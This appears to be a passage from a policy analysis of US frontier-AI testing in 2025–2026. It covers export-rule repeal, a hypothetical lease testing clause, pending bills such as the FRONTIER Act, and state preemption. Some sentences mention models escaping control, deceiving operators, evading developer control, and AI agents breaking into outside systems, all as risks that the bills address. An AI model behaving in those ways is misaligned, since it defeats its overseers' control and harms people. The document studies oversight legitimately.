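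Formal repeal took much longer. The department sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)). The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

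The repeal came on November 19, 2026, as part of a new export rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* by the investment writer Gayed (2026). The new rule took effect on the day of publication. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public comment, so procedure does not explain the eighteen-month wait. The administration seems to have had more trouble agreeing on a replacement than meeting legal requirements.

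The new rule also requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration had called Biden's framework burdensome, but it was willing to regulate data centers to keep computing power from China.

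| Condition | Instrument | End in practice | End in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports by AI developers | Proposed regulation | Never began | Never became law |
| Testing in federal land leases | Executive order | Never began | July 23, 2025 (184 days after the inauguration) |
| Intel's remaining milestones | Signed contract | August 27, 2025 (219 days) | The same day |
| Biden's export licensing and data center framework | Regulation | May 13, 2025 (113 days) | November 19, 2026 (668 days) |

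The regulation formally remained in effect longest, but officials stopped applying it before Trump revoked the January 2025 order. Officials might also have stopped applying a testing regulation, because it would have relied on the testing institute to request and examine models, which an official can stop doing without announcing it.

### If the government had signed a lease in June 2025

Suppose the Department of Energy had moved faster and signed a 30-year lease with an AI developer on June 16, 2025. The lease contains the testing term from Biden's order, and the developer has signed its memorandum with CAISI. Five weeks later, Trump revokes the order.

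The developer's duty would probably survive the revocation, because the department's power to lease land comes from statute and the developer accepted the testing term by signing. But much would depend on the lease's wording. A requirement to "cooperate with CAISI in evaluating its models" would still apply. If the lease instead required the developer to "comply with Executive Order 14141", the developer could argue that there was no longer anything to comply with.

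The administration would then have had five main options.

| Option | Company's consent | How the company could resist | Could a president in 2029 restore testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop asking for models to test | Not needed | It could offer models, but not make CAISI test them | Probably, by asking again |
| Waive the duty in writing | Not needed | It would have little reason to | Yes, if the waiver was temporary |
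| Delete the term by amendment | Needed | It could refuse, or ask for something in return | Only with the company's agreement |
| Declare the term invalid | Not needed | It could go to court, but would have little reason to | Perhaps, by reversing the legal opinion |
| End the whole lease | Not needed if a clause allows it | It could seek damages if the government had no right to end the lease | Only in a new lease |

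A president who wanted data centers built would have had little reason to end the lease. The government could have declared the testing term invalid, as the Natcast case shows, but that would have been needlessly hard because the developer would have accepted a waiver.

The administration might also have kept the term, since its AI Action Plan supported testing by CAISI. A developer that already had a voluntary agreement with CAISI could have met its duty under the lease by continuing to follow that agreement.

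The testing term would have been most at risk if the lease had been amended. Both the developer and the White House would have wanted to remove Biden's costly clean-power term. Once their lawyers were rewriting the lease, they could easily have deleted the testing term too, even if neither side disliked it much. Someone would have had to argue for keeping it, and CAISI, the natural candidate, was not a party to the lease.

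The developer would have had a stronger position if the government had asked for more. If, in spring 2026, with officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, the department had demanded 90 days with every new model before release, the developer could have refused, because Biden's clause did not entitle the government to any set period before a release. If the department had then ended the lease, the developer could have sued for damages.

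Still, the government would have been better off with the clause. It could have reminded the developer of its duty under the lease and asked to evaluate the next model. Without such a duty, it had to rely on a voluntary review and, in Anthropic's case, on export controls. A neglected clause that hasn't been deleted can become useful again when officials' priorities change.

The clause would have been difficult to enforce against a developer that delayed its evaluations. Unless the lease included smaller penalties, the department's main threat would have been to end the lease, which would put billions of dollars of construction at risk over a late evaluation. The developer would know that officials were unlikely to do this. A fee for each missed evaluation, or a ban on expanding the site until the developer caught up, would have been a more believable threat.

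Different drafting could also have made the clause harder to remove. The lease could have provided that the government did not waive the testing duty by failing to request tests, so that a later administration could ask for them after years without any. It could also have required CAISI's written consent to any change to the clause. This would have been a modest protection, because CAISI's director works for the same president, but officials would at least have had to make the decision openly within the government.

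A duty to publish amendments would probably have helped more. Investors learned which conditions Intel no longer had to meet because securities law required the company to report an important contract. GAO found a second chip company that had given the government a right to buy its shares, but did not name it because the details were proprietary. If a privately held developer and the Department of Energy had quietly deleted a testing clause, outsiders might not have found out for years.

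## Bills that would put testing into statute

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 and 2026 on testing or auditing frontier AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. One would require developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for evaluation. Others would give the Commerce Department's testing institute a legal basis or require the biggest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. Unlike Biden's order, none of these three approaches makes testing a condition of using federal land or computing power.

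### How long a statute lasts

A president can revoke an executive order alone, and officials can waive a contract term. Repealing a statute takes a new bill, which must pass the House and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A testing law could therefore survive a president who opposed it as long as a majority of the House or 41 senators wanted to keep it.

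The same hurdles make the law hard to pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law would have to get past an administration that wants light regulation. Overrides are rare, but Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill on January 1, 2021. That law included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which one of the current bills would amend.

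A statute can also stay in force but achieve little. Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another, so a program can exist without a budget. A program may also have too few staff or no power to penalize companies that ignore it. An agency with wide discretion can define the covered models narrowly or require almost nothing of companies. Each of the main bills has at least one of these weaknesses.

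| Bill | Who must accept evaluation | Trigger | Penalty | Role of federal land or compute | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers, by the Department of Energy | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | None | Sent to Senate committee, September 2025 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Nobody; testing stays voluntary | The institute defines the models | None | None | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |
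| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The biggest developers, by licensed private verifiers | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | None | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Nobody, according to the committee's summary | Not applicable | None mentioned | Supplies computing to researchers | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |

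### Mandatory evaluation by the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same as the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Developers would have to take part and provide any information the department needed, which could include a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused could not legally release the model.

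The testing duty would apply to developers wherever they train their models, including in rented space at Paducah, where Biden's clause would have bound only the landlord. It would also apply to companies that release their model weights publicly.

The department would run classified tests of how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons. Its testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Each developer would get a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

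But a developer that took part and supplied everything the department requested could release its model even if it did badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because companies that withhold information face a penalty, and predicts that active regulation would follow. The prediction is plausible because the department's plan must recommend licensing requirements, but Congress would have to enact them.

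The bill provides no money, although classified testing by experts is expensive. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test. An administration that disliked the program could request very little from developers, and they would all still be in compliance. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect the model weights it collects, which would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

The minimum fine of $1 million a day is modest for the largest companies. It would add about 11 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. A court could impose more, because the bill sets no maximum.

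The bill limits what a new administration could change on its own. The Secretary of Energy could not change the definition of a covered model until Congress approved the change by law. That restriction could also leave the definition's computing threshold outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

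Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### A legal basis for the testing institute

The testing institute has no formal authorization from Congress, as FedScoop pointed out. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write it into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer close the institute by announcement. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June.

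Under the June 16 draft, the institute's director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would have helped that same month, when Trump's order on frontier models left the institute out. The committee later made technical changes and added a few tasks, including tracking AI that carries out AI research on its own.

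Testing would remain voluntary. The draft gives the institute no regulatory or enforcement power, and it bars every level of government from using the information a company shares to regulate that company's related activities. The ban would encourage companies to be open, but it could also restrict the use of the institute's own findings. If the institute's tests showed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a regulator might be able to use that finding because the institute produced it, but the company could argue that the tests depended on access it had volunteered.

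The director could publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to release information the company had provided. The draft does not stop the director's superiors from ordering a halt to publication, as officials did in June 2026.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the current budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the draft's cap of 15 technical experts. The cap applies only to experts hired outside the normal federal pay and recruitment rules, but those experts could otherwise earn far more at an AI company. The whole section would expire after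 five years.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also worked on broader rules. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required the testing institute to license private organizations to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the institute. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

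The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents to the government.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and have outsiders audit its compliance every year.
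- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records.

Verifiers would focus on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would have to involve a model that helps with weapons, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A verifier that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could challenge the final order in court.

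This goes further than Biden's lease clause or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because the government could stop a model. But it would rely on private verifiers to find most problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually.

The under secretary would also have considerable discretion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the official raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would stay outside the law. Any increase would have to keep risky models covered and go through public comment, which gives opponents something to challenge in court. Inaction would be harder to challenge. For example, the under secretary could license no verifiers, which would leave the biggest developers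 with nobody to hire.

The bill closes one loophole by counting later training. If a developer used 0.8 × 10^26 operations to build a base model and another 0.5 × 10^26 to improve it, the total would pass the threshold.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23.

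### Public computing, the defense bill and other proposals

The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 at the same June meeting. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies. The committee's summary does not mention testing the models that researchers build with the resource.

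The annual defense authorization bill is another possible route, because Congress passes one nearly every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on one such attempt in September. An antitrust exemption could make it easier for competing developers to cooperate on safety but would not by itself require them to accept testing.

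A bill from other members, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order those developers to act in an emergency, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill deals with models that have already become dangerous, so it would complement testing rather than replace it.

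Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had not published the bill's text and that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

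Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so she will be well placed to shape a bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

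### Public compute or every developer

Supporters of tying testing to public resources argue that companies would be agreeing to it voluntarily. A company that wants a federal site or time on a national laboratory's supercomputer can accept the terms in exchange for something valuable, or go elsewhere. The government can enforce the terms by withdrawing access instead of suing for a fine. Republicans who oppose regulating private companies might also accept conditions on the use of government property. The Institute for Progress makes a similar case for security requirements in its proposal for special compute zones.

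Consent also reduces the legal risk. A company forced to hand over its weights could argue that the government had taken its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide manufacturers to submit safety data before selling their products. It held that trade secrets can be property, but that companies which submitted data knowing how the government could use it had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

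The same case also helps supporters of a testing law that covers every developer, because the only benefit Monsanto received was access to the market. In 2015 the Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, distinguishing raisins from hazardous products. A model that could help someone build a weapon is easier to compare to a pesticide than to raisins. A general testing law would still face more lawsuits than a lease term, but its legal position is stronger than the argument from consent suggests.

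The main objection to tying testing to public resources is that companies can avoid the tests by building on private land, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to do so. The condition could also discourage responsible companies from using federal sites. The general bills avoid this because they apply to developers wherever they build.

But a general threshold also misses some models. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act has the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. A partner could train a powerful biology model on Lux, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Neither bill would cover that model, but a condition in the laboratory's user agreement would.

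Congress should probably use both triggers. The general duty should cover large commercial models, since their developers may not need federal help. A condition on public computing could cover smaller scientific models with dangerous uses, many of which researchers may build on government machines. Applying the condition to every user of the National AI Research Resource would mostly burden students and academics whose models pose little risk.

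### Opposition and the charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of mandatory testing argue that it would slow American companies and help China. Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Solender reported that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Two weeks later, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, which suggests that he objects more to mandates than to safety measures.

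How much a testing law would slow developers depends on its design. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not require developers to wait for test results before releasing a model, so it would delay them mainly through paperwork. A law that required government approval before every release could delay models for months if the testers were understaffed. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, an administration could also use a staff shortage to let every model through or to hold up a company it disliked.

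Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- "speed limits" on AI that improves itself;
- government control over the pace of frontier development.

The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei opposes a general pause.

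David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to serve itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Some people who favor regulation share the suspicion. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

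Rules can favor big companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. But a compulsory wait between models would most hold back the leading developer, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic, and the FRONTIER Act would put its most expensive duties on the richest companies. Regulatory capture is a more serious danger in the choice of evaluators, because an auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show they are independent of the industry, and government auditors would report on this every year. The charge of capture is therefore a better argument for government testers than against mandatory testing.

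### State laws and federal preemption

A new president cannot revoke a state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-safety laws.

These laws require disclosure more than testing, and none requires developers to submit their models to a government evaluator like CAISI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. For example, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024.

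The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states whose laws the department considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the lasting way to remove one is for Congress to preempt it by replacing or blocking it with federal law.

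The Great American AI Act would have preempted many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall.

The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

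Preemption could make safety rules less durable if it replaced several state laws with one federal law that a later administration declined to enforce. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue developers that break its transparency and verification rules. If the federal government stopped enforcing the law, California could still sue a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, but only the Secretary of Commerce could order a dangerous model suspended.
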